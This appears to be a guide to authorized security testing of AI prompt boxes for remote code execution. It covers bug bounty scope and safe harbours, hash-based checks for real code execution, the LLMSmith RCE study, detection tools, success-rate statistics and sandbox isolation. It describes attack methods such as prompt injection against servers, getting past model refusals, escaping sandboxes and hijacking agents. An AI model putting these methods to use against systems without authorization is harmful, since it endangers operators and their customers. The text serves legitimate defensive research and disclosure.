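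Participants mentioned contract law more often than any other legal risk, ahead of the CFAA, copyright law and Britain's Computer Misuse Act. Research often breaks a website's terms of service, and some terms restrict both testing and publishing the results. Van Buren has made it harder to treat such a breach as a crime, but the company can still close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract. The company can remove most of this risk by giving permission in advance. In 2024, 23 AI experts called for legal and technical protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and more than 350 others signed an open letter in support.

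## Getting permission: company policies, bug bounties and safe harbours

A company can give outsiders permission to test by publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy, which states what they may test and where to send their findings. If it also pays for valid reports, it runs a bug bounty. Either may include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over research that follows the rules. If a company has published nothing, a tester needs written permission from someone with the authority to give it.

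### Whose permission counts

Suppose the online shop rents its server from Google Cloud and its sales box uses Anthropic's model, Claude. Google and Anthropic both run bounties, but neither covers the box, so permission to run commands on the shop's server has to come from the shop. Google's general bounty rules (February 2025 version) do not authorize tests of applications that belong to Google Cloud customers, though the customers can authorize them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers only systems that Anthropic owns, operates or controls, and excludes a contractor's system even if it has an Anthropic web address.

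The shop can only speak for its own systems. If the maker of a chatbot add-on handles the conversation on its own servers, the tester needs the maker's permission too. A tester can identify most of the companies involved without sending a single unusual request:

1. Use the box normally and watch, in the browser's developer tools, which addresses the page contacts. Requests to a chatbot company's domain suggest that this company handles the conversation.
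2. Read the site's terms and privacy notice, which often name the model's supplier and the hosting company.
3. Look up the domain and the server's IP address in the public WHOIS registers, which can show who holds them. Google recommends this check because vendors or partners run some Google-branded services, and Google cannot authorize tests on their behalf.
4. Look for each company's policy. It may be on a page headed "security" or "responsible disclosure", on a bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, or in a small file called security.txt that many sites keep at a standard address.

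These steps may not show where the model's code runs. Only the shop can confirm that, because the traffic between its server and other companies' servers does not pass through the visitor's browser.

### Reading a policy before the first test

A policy's scope is the list of systems it covers, and its exclusions remove particular systems or kinds of flaw. "Out of scope" can mean that the company won't pay for a finding or that it hasn't permitted the test at all. Under Google's general rules, flaws in a newly acquired company typically earn no payment for the first six months. The rule on Cloud customers' applications concerns permission, and someone who tests one without asking the customer has no authorization from anyone. The July 2024 version of OpenAI's security bounty rules also limits testing to the systems in scope.

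Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 2026 requires testers to open accounts with the email alias that HackerOne gives them and to add a header, a line of information sent with a web request, containing their HackerOne username. Anthropic says this helps it investigate and confirm reports. OpenAI and Google allow testers to use only their own accounts. Google also recommends a separate account for testing, because it cannot guarantee to restore one that its systems disable during a test. For the sales box, a tester could ask the shop for two test accounts and try to reach the second from the first, to check whether one supplier can read another's figures.

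Bounty policies can change suddenly. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its bounty for open-source software. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, reports that automated submissions had risen sharply and that Google considered the vast majority invalid. Google plans an update in early 2027. Anthropic moved its programme in May 2026, and the old page now directs people to the new bounty (Anthropic, 2026). Under its bounty policy, a vulnerability disclosed before an update stays subject to the earlier version. The wording refers to the date of disclosure, so someone who tests under one version and reports under the next may be subject to the new terms. A tester should save a dated copy of the policy on the day of the test and read the policy again before reporting.

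All three companies invite researchers to ask any questions that remain. In a useful request, the researcher names the exact page and accounts involved, describes the kind of test planned, and asks whether the company permits it. For a prompt box, the researcher should ask specifically about trying to make it run code, because a company that agrees to a chatbot test may expect only attempts to provoke rude answers. The reply has to come from someone who can speak for the company, so a friendly answer from a support agent is weak evidence of permission, and an answer from the chatbot is no evidence at all.

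### When a site has no policy

Many sites with a prompt box belong to small shops whose owners have probably never thought about a disclosure policy. The tester can write to the owner for permission, test a private copy of the software, or leave the site alone.

Writing to the owner takes little effort, but it can weaken a tester's legal position. Silence isn't consent, and a refusal is worse, since anyone who goes ahead after one plainly knew that the owner objected. The first letter also should not ask for money, because an owner who has never heard of bug bounties could easily read a vague warning and a request for payment as extortion.

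Testers can avoid the website owner's systems altogether by testing a private copy. Many prompt boxes are built from open-source components such as PandasAI, which a tester can install on their own computer with invented sales data. A flaw found this way is more useful than one found on a single website, because the component's developers can fix it for everyone who uses it. A free trial of a commercial add-on usually runs on the maker's servers, so it does not count as a private copy. If a private copy sends its prompts to a commercial model, the supplier's terms still apply to them. Testers can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own machine.

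Testing a private copy cannot show how a particular shop has set up the component or whether it runs in a sandbox. Trying a flaw found in the copy on the live site, even once, would be the unauthorized test that the copy was meant to avoid. The tester can instead tell the shop that it appears to use a vulnerable component and let the shop check.

If the owner doesn't answer and there is no copy to test, the remaining choice is to leave the site alone. Belgium and Portugal offer some legal protection to people who test without the owner's consent, but only under the strict conditions described earlier.

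### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compared

These three programmes matter to testers partly because other companies imitate them, and their differences affect tests of prompt boxes. OpenAI's security bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities. In March, OpenAI (2026) added a safety bounty for AI misuse that could cause real harm without being a conventional security flaw. Google opened a dedicated AI programme in October 2025 alongside its general one.

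| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the programme covers | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Security flaws, plus AI misuse under the safety bounty | Flaws in its web services, plus listed AI attacks under the AI programme |
| Jailbreaks | Out of scope; report by email | Out of scope in both public bounties | Out of scope; report through the product's feedback button |
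| Prompt injection against another user | Not mentioned by name | Safety bounty, if it works at least half the time | Covered if it causes a listed harm, such as changing the victim's data |
| Accounts | HackerOne email alias and identifying header | Own accounts only | Own accounts only; separate test account advised |
| Legal promise | No legal action, if Anthropic alone judges that the researcher acted in good faith | Authorization and safe harbour for tests that follow the rules | None in the general rules |

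*Anthropic's terms date from May 2026. OpenAI's are the security rules of July 2024 and the safety bounty of March 2026. Google's are the general rules of February 2025 and the AI programme as launched in October 2025; its rules page has the current text.*

All three companies want reports of flaws that let a command run on their own servers, outside any sandbox. OpenAI's rules exclude code that runs inside ChatGPT's Python sandbox, because running code there is an intended feature.

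SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists the AI attacks that qualified at launch. They include changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive information without the user's approval, stealing a model's parameters and switching on server-side features without authorization. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the programme covers issues in which interaction with a model is an integral part of the flaw. A prompt that starts a command on a Google server fits that description. Google's general rules also list server-side code execution, for which the standard reward reached $101,010 in early 2025, so a tester with such a finding has good reason to ask which programme applies.

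OpenAI has also raised its rewards. Its security bounty paid at most $20,000 in July 2024. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that exceptional critical findings can now earn $100,000 before bonuses, while other critical flaws in core products earn up to $30,000. Such sums give testers a motive to stretch a policy's wording, which makes the legal clauses more important.

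Anthropic's safe harbour protects researchers who, in the company's "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow its policy. Under the policy, Anthropic will generally presume good faith in anyone who keeps to its research guidelines, but it decides any dispute about whether a test went too far. OpenAI's 2024 rules give the company similar discretion over the size of a reward but not over good faith.

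The wording of the promise also matters, because the main American offences depend on a lack of authorization. OpenAI tells researchers that they are "authorized" to test in compliance with its policy. GitHub, the code-hosting company, goes further and says it considers research under its bounty authorized under both the CFAA and copyright law. Anthropic promises not to take legal action but does not use the word "authorized". The difference may never decide a case, since a bounty that invites people to look for flaws implies permission. Still, a researcher who faces a prosecutor would rather have a document that grants authorization than one that only promises not to sue.

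Exclusions are also difficult to apply to a prompt box because many attempts to reach a server begin with prompt injection. A successful attempt reveals an infrastructure flaw, which is in scope, but a failed one leaves only what looks like a jailbreak in the logs. OpenAI's 2024 rules deal with this fairly well, because they extend the safe harbour to research on model behaviour even though OpenAI pays nothing for it. Anthropic's policy has no such provision. Anthropic asks researchers to test solely to identify vulnerabilities, so notes written beforehand about what each prompt was meant to reach would help show that a failed attempt had that purpose.

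### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

Google has explained its reasons most fully. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its harm hard to assess. Bounties pay the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be an infinite number of jailbreaks for any model, so preventing them all may be impossible.

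A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so when Google's staff fail to reproduce a report, they can't tell whether the report is wrong or the behaviour appears once in a hundred tries. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) adds that a feedback button inside the product captures details engineers need for diagnosis, such as the model's version. According to OpenAI's 2024 rules, safety problems are rarely separate bugs that someone can fix directly, and fixing them often takes substantial research.

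Brown and Jaycox report that academics and bug hunters consistently said "do more", and that Google planned to fund selected researchers to study jailbreaks. Transluce, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, takes a position between the two camps in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It treats most weaknesses in a model's safeguards as behavioural flaws, but classes a few as security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of requests.

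The companies' own bounty programmes partly support Transluce. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. In 2026, OpenAI raised its reward for a universal jailbreak in a similar programme to $50,000. Researchers must apply to join either programme, and Anthropic's participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes show that a company can run a bounty for jailbreaks if it defines success narrowly. Reviewers can grade the answers to a fixed set of questions, and limiting the prize to universal methods reduces near-duplicate submissions.

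Google's reasons therefore justify refusing to pay for every ordinary jailbreak, but not leaving the researcher open to a lawsuit or a ban. A researcher who submits a duplicate is no less deserving of protection because duplicates are hard to spot. The first reason also does not apply to indirect prompt injection, because the harm then reaches someone else's session. OpenAI's safety bounty accepts reports of this attack if it reliably hijacks a victim's AI agent, and it addresses the difficulty of reproducing results by requiring the behaviour to appear at least 50 per cent of the time.

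### HackerOne's two safe harbours

HackerOne hosts bounty programmes for other organizations and offers them standard legal wording, so researchers don't have to interpret a new promise for every company. Its Gold Standard Safe Harbor dates from 2022 and covers conventional security research on websites, software and infrastructure. In January, HackerOne (2026) announced a second version, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor.

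The Gold Standard uses almost the same definition of good-faith research as the Department of Justice's charging policy, which concerns tests for security flaws. Much AI research looks for other problems, such as unsafe advice or ways round a model's refusals. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, says the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne's new framework covers tests of model behaviour, including attempts to bypass safety measures.

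A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* commits to treat such research as authorized and not to sue or report the researcher. It also grants a limited exemption from any of its terms of service that would interfere with the research. According to HackerOne's announcement, adopters will also support a researcher if third parties bring claims over authorized work.

Testing a prompt box for operating-system access is a search for a security flaw, so the Gold Standard already fits. The AI version mainly helps with the prompts sent during testing, including failed ones that resemble jailbreaks, and with terms of service that forbid them. It covers research reported while the programme is active, so a tester who finds nothing may want to send a short note saying so.

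HackerOne's guidance says that companies should protect researchers by default, should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and should never withdraw protection afterwards. If the parties cannot agree, they should look to common research practice. Some HackerOne customers do not meet this standard. Anthropic's "sole determination" clause, for example, conflicts with the advice against deciding good faith alone. Anthropic's earlier disclosure programme on HackerOne kept the clause even though its record there listed the Gold Standard as adopted, which left researchers with two inconsistent promises.

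It is unclear which companies have adopted the AI version. HackerOne's announcement named well-known customers, including Anthropic, but did not say that any had signed up. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's current bounty policy, the entries for both safe harbours are blank, which does not prove that Anthropic refused them. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment. Companies that adopt either version display a badge on their HackerOne page. New programmes get the Gold Standard by default, while the AI version is a separate choice. Neither safe harbour widens a programme's scope, so the sales box is not covered if it is missing from the list of systems.

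### What a safe harbour cannot do

A safe harbour is one company's promise about its own conduct. It doesn't bind prosecutors, who can bring a case even if the company objects, though a clear statement of authorization would make a hacking charge harder to prove. It doesn't bind third parties either. HackerOne's AI safe harbour applies only to systems that the company adopting it owns or controls, and OpenAI tells safety bounty participants who test connections between its models and outside tools to obey the tool providers' terms.

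Even if the shop adopts the strongest wording available, a tester's command could run on the add-on maker's server and expose another retailer's customers. The maker, the other retailer and those customers have promised the tester nothing. The shop's duty to "support" the tester might only require it to confirm that it authorized the test. A company's promise may also be limited by its own legal duties. Anthropic's promise is subject to its compliance with applicable laws, and its promise to protect a researcher's name has an exception for court orders.

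### Proposals for wider protection

Academic researchers were asking for this kind of protection before HackerOne wrote its AI version. In 2024, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues examined the policies of seven leading AI developers and found that none fully protected independent evaluation. They proposed a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws.

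Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same group, contrasts this with a pledge several of the companies made at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. More than a year later, some paid for security findings, but few protected safety research, and their terms of service still prohibited much of it. The brief recommends that policymakers prioritise a safe harbour.

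A second proposal, from March 2025, deals with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarize the 34-author paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They say that many researchers either keep flaws to themselves or tell only one developer when a flaw affects several. The paper offers a standard report form, legal wording that companies can copy and a design for bounties that cover flaws beyond security. It also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to every company concerned. Such a centre would help with prompt boxes, since one add-on may serve thousands of websites and no single site owner can warn the rest.

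HackerOne says its AI safe harbour aligns with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* and with the June 2024 proposal by Klyman and colleagues, so both have had some influence on the wording companies can use. Adoption is still voluntary, and the companies most likely to adopt such wording already have security teams and lawyers. The small shops in the survey by Kaya and colleagues mostly have neither, so a tester who wants to test one of their prompt boxes still has to write and ask for permission.

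## Testing whether a command really ran

A tester with permission asks the AI prompt box on a shop's website to list the files on its server. The reply lists a settings file, a folder of logs and a Python program. The tester cannot tell whether the server produced this list or the model made it up. Language models are trained on many file listings, so an invented one contains names that a real server would probably have.

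Some security teams use this ability to fool attackers. A honeypot is a decoy computer that defenders leave exposed to watch what intruders do. *LLMHoney* (2025) describes one where a language model makes up the replies of a Linux command line. The software also tracks a pretend file system to keep the replies consistent, but no commands run on a real operating system. A tester who gets consistent listings from several requests may therefore still be seeing invented output.

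Research on honeypots describes a few signs that a system is fake. *Design and Development of an Intelligent LLM-based LDAP Honeypot* (2025) mentions slow replies and wrong dates or times. Neither helps much with a prompt box, because slow replies are normal there and many operators put the current date in the system prompt. *SoK* (2025), a review of honeypots that use language models, describes a more useful sign, which is that a simulated system reports success without carrying out the command. A tester therefore needs a result that only a running program could have produced.

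Companies have seen enough mistaken reports to write rules about them. Under its 2024 bug bounty rules, OpenAI treats a model's imitation of a computer running code as a hallucination and pays nothing for reports of it.

### Invented results from boxes with real tools

A prompt box that can't run code may return made-up output. During the research for LLMSmith, the study described below, one application gave an odd answer when asked to print a few lines of a file. The developer and the source code confirmed that the application couldn't execute anything.

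Models also invent results in systems that have working tools. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models on tasks that required simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, 0 to 42.5 per cent of runs contained a reported tool result although no tool had run. The cause was largely the software around the model. In 462 of the 469 runs where a commercial model used no tool, it had written a request for the tool and a final answer in the same reply. The software took the final answer and stopped before carrying out the request.

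In a smaller trial with real tools, including a Python interpreter, four OpenAI models invented results in 11.6 per cent of runs, compared with 13.8 per cent with simulated tools. The models are now old, and newer ones may invent results less often. The rates also depend on the surrounding software. One model called tools in 61 per cent of runs under Gurram's set-up and in 93.5 per cent when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

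People are poor at spotting such answers. Three annotators judged 100 of Gurram's runs from only a description of each task, and in eight cases at least two of them accepted a plausible result from a model that had run nothing. An invented answer is also weak evidence that a box is safe, because the same box may run the code the next time someone asks.

### A result the model cannot guess

The usual solution is to ask for a hash. A hash function turns any text into a string of set length, and the same text always gives the same string. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 digits and letters. Changing one character of the text changes the whole hash unpredictably, so the only known way to get the right hash is to compute it.

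1. The tester generates a random string of 20 or more characters on their own computer, calculates its hash there and keeps the hash out of the conversation.
2. In a new session, the tester asks the box to calculate the hash of that string with a program.
3. The tester compares all 64 characters of the reply with the stored answer.
4. The tester repeats the test in another new session with another random string.

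The string has to be new because the hashes of common words are easy to look up. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an older hash function has this weakness because anyone can calculate the hashes of common terms in advance. A model's training data may also contain the hash of "password" many times, but it cannot contain the hash of a string created on the day of the test. A new string also guards against a stored reply, and a new session keeps earlier answers from influencing the next one.

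Blind guessing would succeed once in 2²⁵⁶ attempts, so a model could realistically fake the hash only by working through the procedure in writing. SHA-256 puts even a short text through 64 rounds of exact operations on 32-bit numbers, and a single error makes the result wrong. A strong model with plenty of time might conceivably manage it. The tester can rule this out by asking for 10,000 successive hashes, each taken of the one before. A server does that in a fraction of a second, but a model would have to write out hundreds of thousands of rounds.

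A wrong answer is harder to interpret. The model may have answered without using its tool, or written a faulty program. The tester may also have left an invisible line break at the end of the string, which changes the hash completely. It is worth checking the string and trying several more sessions before concluding that the box doesn't run code.

A correct hash shows that a program ran but not where, because the hash would be the same on any computer. The program could have run on the shop's server, in a sandbox, on the model supplier's machines or in the tester's own browser. A correct hash also doesn't show that the tester can run any program they like, because some boxes give the model a fixed set of functions, and one of them might calculate hashes.

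A tester can also try to make the box contact a server that the tester controls. The server's log records any visit, and generated text alone cannot create an entry in it. But a box with an ordinary page-fetching tool can produce the same entry without running a command, and a sandbox without internet access produces no entry even when code runs. The hash test has neither problem, so it is the better first test.

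### LLMSmith's search for dangerous functions

*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) was the first systematic study of RCE in applications built on language models. The study's system, LLMSmith, looked for flaws in frameworks, the programming libraries developers use to build such applications, and then tested live applications to see whether the flaws could be exploited.

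Frameworks are large. LangChain, one of the best known, had more than 1,600 Python files, and tracing every path through them was too slow. LLMSmith therefore worked backwards:

1. It started from a function that executes text as code or as an operating-system command.
2. It searched the framework for files that mentioned this function and worked out which functions in those files called it.
3. It then looked for the callers of those callers, and continued until it reached a function that application developers use directly.

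Each result is a call chain, a list of functions in which each calls the next. In LangChain, one chain ran from a function for asking questions about a table of data to Python's instruction for executing code. LLMSmith found 51 chains in 11 frameworks in about 44 seconds. PyCG, an existing analysis tool, found 13 and failed to finish within an hour on four of the frameworks.

LLMSmith saved time by not checking whether a visitor's text could travel along a chain. Liu and colleagues checked that by hand and found that 44 of the 51 chains could lead to arbitrary code execution. The other seven could not because, for example, an outsider could not control what reached the dangerous function, or the framework's protections worked.

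The study reports 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed RCE and one let an attacker read and write files. Ten of the 11 frameworks had at least one, and the exception, Auto-GPT, ran generated code in a separate container. A prompt could trigger 17 of the flaws, while the rest required a malicious file or a direct request to the framework's programming interface. The team received 13 CVEs, six of them with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Three of the flaws were in PandasAI, the library behind the sales box example. PandasAI already had a home-made sandbox, but Liu and colleagues got round it, and NVIDIA's researchers later got round the library's defences too.

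### Choosing and testing the applications

A vulnerable framework is dangerous only if someone has built a reachable application on it. To find such applications, Liu and colleagues searched GitHub for code that used any of six vulnerable functions and found 453 projects. Their descriptions contained 2,398 web addresses, most of them irrelevant. Automatic filters reduced these to 157, and 65 of those led to a hosted application. The team then removed applications that were broken, closed to the public or not using a vulnerable function, which left 24 with public source code.

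They also looked for applications whose code they could not see, searching social networks and two directories of AI products for typical keywords from the GitHub projects, such as "data analysis" and "csv". They found 136 candidates, of which 27 were usable, bringing the total to 51 applications.

LLMSmith tested each application in stages. It first made a trivial request to see whether the application worked. To check for hallucination, it then asked the application to hash a random string, decode some base85-encoded text and work out a complicated sum. An application passed if it got at least two right. Next, LLMSmith tried to run a simple system command, and if that failed, it tried to get round the model's refusals or the restrictions on the code. The last two stages, which went much further than anyone needs to go to prove a flaw, tested whether the server could connect to an outside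 machine and whether an attacker could install a program that kept control of it.

| Result | Applications, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Passed the check for hallucination | 20 |
| Ran system commands (RCE) | 16 |
| Allowed SQL injection instead | 1 |
| Connected to an outside machine | 16 |
| Could give an attacker lasting control of the server | 14 |
| Could give an attacker full administrator rights | 4 |

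*Results for live applications in the study by Liu and colleagues.*

LLMSmith exploited 17 of the 51 applications. Seven of the 16 with RCE ran commands on a plain request. In another seven, LLMSmith had to overcome the model's instructions or refusals, and in two it had to get past restrictions on the code.

The team chose applications that looked likely to have the flaw, so these results do not mean that a third of all prompt boxes are vulnerable. The success rate was 58 per cent where the source code was public and 11 per cent where it was not. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to source code helping attackers, but the way they selected applications must explain some of it. They had confirmed that the first group used a vulnerable function, whereas they found most of the second group by keywords, and nine of those 27 applications could not run code.

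Thirteen of the 34 failures were applications that malfunctioned during the tests, so nobody knows whether they were vulnerable. Excluding them raises the success rate from 33 to 45 per cent. Only two applications resisted because of a recognizable protection, which was to run the generated code in the visitor's browser. Such an application can return a correct hash without any risk to its server.

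### Why the old arithmetic test has weakened

LLMSmith's check used a calculation that multiplied an eight-digit number by a five-digit one, divided the product by a six-digit number and added another product. Chatbots in 2023 could rarely do this without a program, so a correct answer was good evidence that code had run, though it is much weaker evidence today.

In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by whether models could do them unaided. The easy arithmetic included multiplying a three-digit number by a two-digit one, and the hard arithmetic involved numbers in the trillions. All six models tested were open-weight and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 can probably do harder arithmetic. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) finds that accuracy depends on both the total number of digits and how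 many are not zero, so a long number with many zeros is easier to multiply than its length suggests.

Current models can also write out a long calculation before they answer, which helps with both decoding and arithmetic. Decoding Base85 turns each group of five characters into a number of up to ten digits, and a model can work through a short message step by step. An application could therefore pass the two-out-of-three check without running any code, even if it got the hash wrong. A tester using this check today should judge the result by the hash. Many chatbots also have a calculator that can only do arithmetic, so a correct sum doesn't show that the application can run other code.

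LLMSmith used the sum only to decide which applications looked capable of running code. Its main result, RCE in 16 of them, is based on later stages, including connections that reached the researchers' own machine.

### What later detection tools add

Later tools automate much of what Liu and colleagues did by hand. They mostly use taint analysis, which tracks untrusted input through a program to see whether it reaches a dangerous function. *Agent Audit* (2026) applies this to applications where a model can call tools. It recognizes 12 ways programmers mark a function as a tool, and gives more weight to suspicious operations inside these functions because a model may supply the values. It lowers its confidence if the program first checks or safely quotes those values.

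Taint analysis is difficult at the point where text enters the model. Ordinary software copies or changes data by fixed rules, but a model may paraphrase a visitor's request, ignore half of it or use it only to decide which tool to call. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) addresses this with PRISM, which first predicts whether a given piece of user text can influence the model's output, then checks whether that output can reach a dangerous function in the program.

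NeuroTaint, the system in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), uses the complete log of a run, including prompts, tool calls and anything the model stored in memory, to reconstruct which source influenced each dangerous action. This can catch an instruction that a model read in one session and acted on in another. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) uses fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs, to search for flaws that appear only when several tools work in sequence.

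These tools help a developer, or a tester with a private copy, much more than an outsider testing a live website, who usually has neither the source code nor the internal logs. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of programs that run AI agents on a user's own computer, concludes that some facts an auditor needs cannot be recovered even from the source code. A warning from any of these tools is a reason to run a test, and on a live site the hash remains the simplest way to see whether code runs.

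A private copy also lets the tester separate the software's behaviour from the model's. When Ma and colleagues built tests for the flaws in their collection, they saved representative attack outputs and fed the same ones to the software in every run, so the model's randomness could not affect whether a test triggered the flaw. A tester can do the same to show that the software is vulnerable, and separately count how often the model produces the dangerous output.

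### How often does it work?

One correct hash is enough to show that a box ran code once. The company that receives the report will also want to reproduce the result, but its staff may miss a flaw that works only some of the time. If an attack succeeds in 30 per cent of sessions, three attempts will all fail about 34 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The staff would need nine attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. If the report gives the success rate, they can work out how many attempts to make.

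Researchers in this field began repeating their tests early on. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) tried each attack five times in a pilot study of ten commercial products and recorded the success rate. They also considered what each success meant. When one coding assistant printed a phrase they had requested inside a snippet of web code, they counted it as weak evidence because the assistant was built to write such code.

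Some reports are accepted only if the attack succeeds often enough. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, requires an agent hijack to work at least 50 per cent of the time. According to SecurityWeek, the programme pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems. OpenAI's announcement doesn't set a number of attempts, so the tester has to choose one and explain what the result shows.

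Suppose a tester uses two of their own accounts, one as the attacker and one as the victim, and runs the same attack in ten new sessions. If it succeeds in eight, could the true success rate be only one half, with the additional successes occurring by chance?

If the true success rate is exactly one half, each session is like a fair coin toss. Ten sessions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Of these, 45 contain exactly eight successes, 10 contain nine and one contains ten.

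- Eight or more successes: (45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 = 56 ÷ 1,024, or 5.5 per cent.
- Nine or more successes: (10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 = 11 ÷ 1,024, or 1.1 per cent.

If the true rate were one half, luck would produce a result this good about once in 18 sets of ten, or 5.5 per cent of the time. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is above one half, and nine successes would be much stronger evidence. The 5.5 per cent is not the probability that the true rate is one half.

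The same method shows how little ten sessions can settle.

| True success rate | Chance of 5 or more in 10 | Chance of 8 or more in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 62% | 5.5% |
| 70% | 95% | 38% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 93% |

An attack that exactly meets OpenAI's threshold will succeed fewer than five times in 38 per cent of such tests. One that works only 30 per cent of the time will appear to qualify in 15 per cent of them. Even an attack that works 70 per cent of the time will usually succeed fewer than eight times.

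A range shows the uncertainty in a success rate better than a single percentage does. Gurram reports rates with Wilson intervals, a standard way of giving the range of true rates that fit a count reasonably well. Eight successes in ten and 16 in 20 are both 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 49 to 94 per cent for the first and from 58 to 92 per cent for the second. Only the second interval is entirely above the threshold of one half.

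The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent and that the tester reports all of them. Ten attempts in one conversation, as in the TicketOracle experiment, are not independent. Ten separate conversations may not be either if the product remembers earlier ones, so the tester should turn that memory off or clear it. A tester who runs several sets and reports only the best breaks the second assumption. If the true success rate is one half, there is about a 25 per cent chance that at least one of five sets of ten will reach eight successes. The tester should decide on the number of sessions beforehand and stop there.

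Tests need repeating even when a model's randomness is turned down. Gurram ran one model twice on the same tasks at temperature 0, which is supposed to make its choices as predictable as possible. The two runs received different labels on about 15 per cent of tasks.

### What to write down

A log lets someone else check the count and repeat the test. The tester should start it before the first session with the planned number of attempts and a definition of success, such as "all 64 characters of the hash match". Otherwise it is tempting to count a near miss once the results are in. For each session, the log should then record:

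- the date, the time and the time zone, so the operator can find the request in its own records;
- the page address, the test account and the name of the model, if the site shows it;
- whether the session was new and whether any memory feature was on;
- the exact text sent, including any file or page that the model was asked to read;
- the random string and the hash that the tester calculated independently;
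- the complete reply, including error messages, and whether it met the definition of success.

Failed sessions need the same detail as successful ones. If the first six attempts succeed and the last four fail, the operator may have changed the model or blocked the attack partway through, and a reader couldn't tell that from "six out of ten" alone. Recording the time of each attempt also helps when a company updates its model between the test and the report.

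Screenshots show what a visitor would see, but they cut off long replies and are easy to edit. The text itself is better evidence, and the browser's developer tools can save the traffic between the page and the server. The saved file often includes the token that keeps the tester logged in, so the tester should remove it before sending the file to anyone.

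## Telling an intended sandbox from a vulnerability

A correct hash shows that a prompt box ran code, but some companies sell code execution as a feature. Anyone can ask ChatGPT to list the files on the machine where it runs Python, which is a normal use of the product. The same list from the sales box described earlier would reveal a serious flaw, because that box has no sandbox. The tester therefore has to find out what the code can reach and what the operator meant to keep away from it.

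### How operators build a sandbox

Operators have three common ways to isolate generated code. A container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel or a careless setting can let the code escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel, which makes escape harder. WebAssembly code runs inside a browser or another program and can use only the functions that program provides. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents a working prototype of each that limits an AI agent's commands to the folders and network addresses the user allows.

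When Park examined ChatGPT's data-analysis feature, each container ran a small web server. This server received files and Python code from OpenAI's other servers, passed the code to an interpreter and sent back the result. Visitors never connected to the container directly.

OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a guide for developers, calls a container "a fully sandboxed virtual machine" and says that OpenAI discards its data after 20 minutes without use. Developers can add the Code Interpreter tool to their own products, so a file list from a shop's prompt box may come from a rented container on OpenAI's computers and show nothing about the shop's server. But developers can also choose which container handles each request, and a shop that used one container for all its suppliers would mix their files, however well OpenAI had isolated that container from everything else.

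When code runs in the browser, the page where the user is logged in needs protection. ChatGPT shows previews of generated web pages from a separate domain so that code in a preview can't read the user's cookies or conversations. *ChatGPT share links bypassed sandboxes through math embeds* (O'Shei, 2026) describes how researchers at Parameter Labs got past this separation. With a single shared link, an attacker could have read a victim's private chats. OpenAI fixed the problem two days after the researchers disclosed it. The attack ran no commands on OpenAI's servers, which shows that a tester who looks only for operating-system access can miss a serious flaw.

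### What a visitor is meant to see

Much of what a visitor finds inside a container looks private. Willison (2026) explored ChatGPT's container in January and described it in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*. The container ran programs in a dozen languages, including Bash, the usual Linux command line. It could install published software packages through an internal OpenAI service and download a file from the web if the address had already come up in the conversation, but it could not otherwise connect to the internet. Free accounts had the same features.

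*Prompt Injecting Your Way to Shell* (Figueroa, 2024), an earlier exploration of the container, describes a level of control that "feels like full access". In a sense it is full access, but to a machine that OpenAI gives one user temporarily and then deletes.

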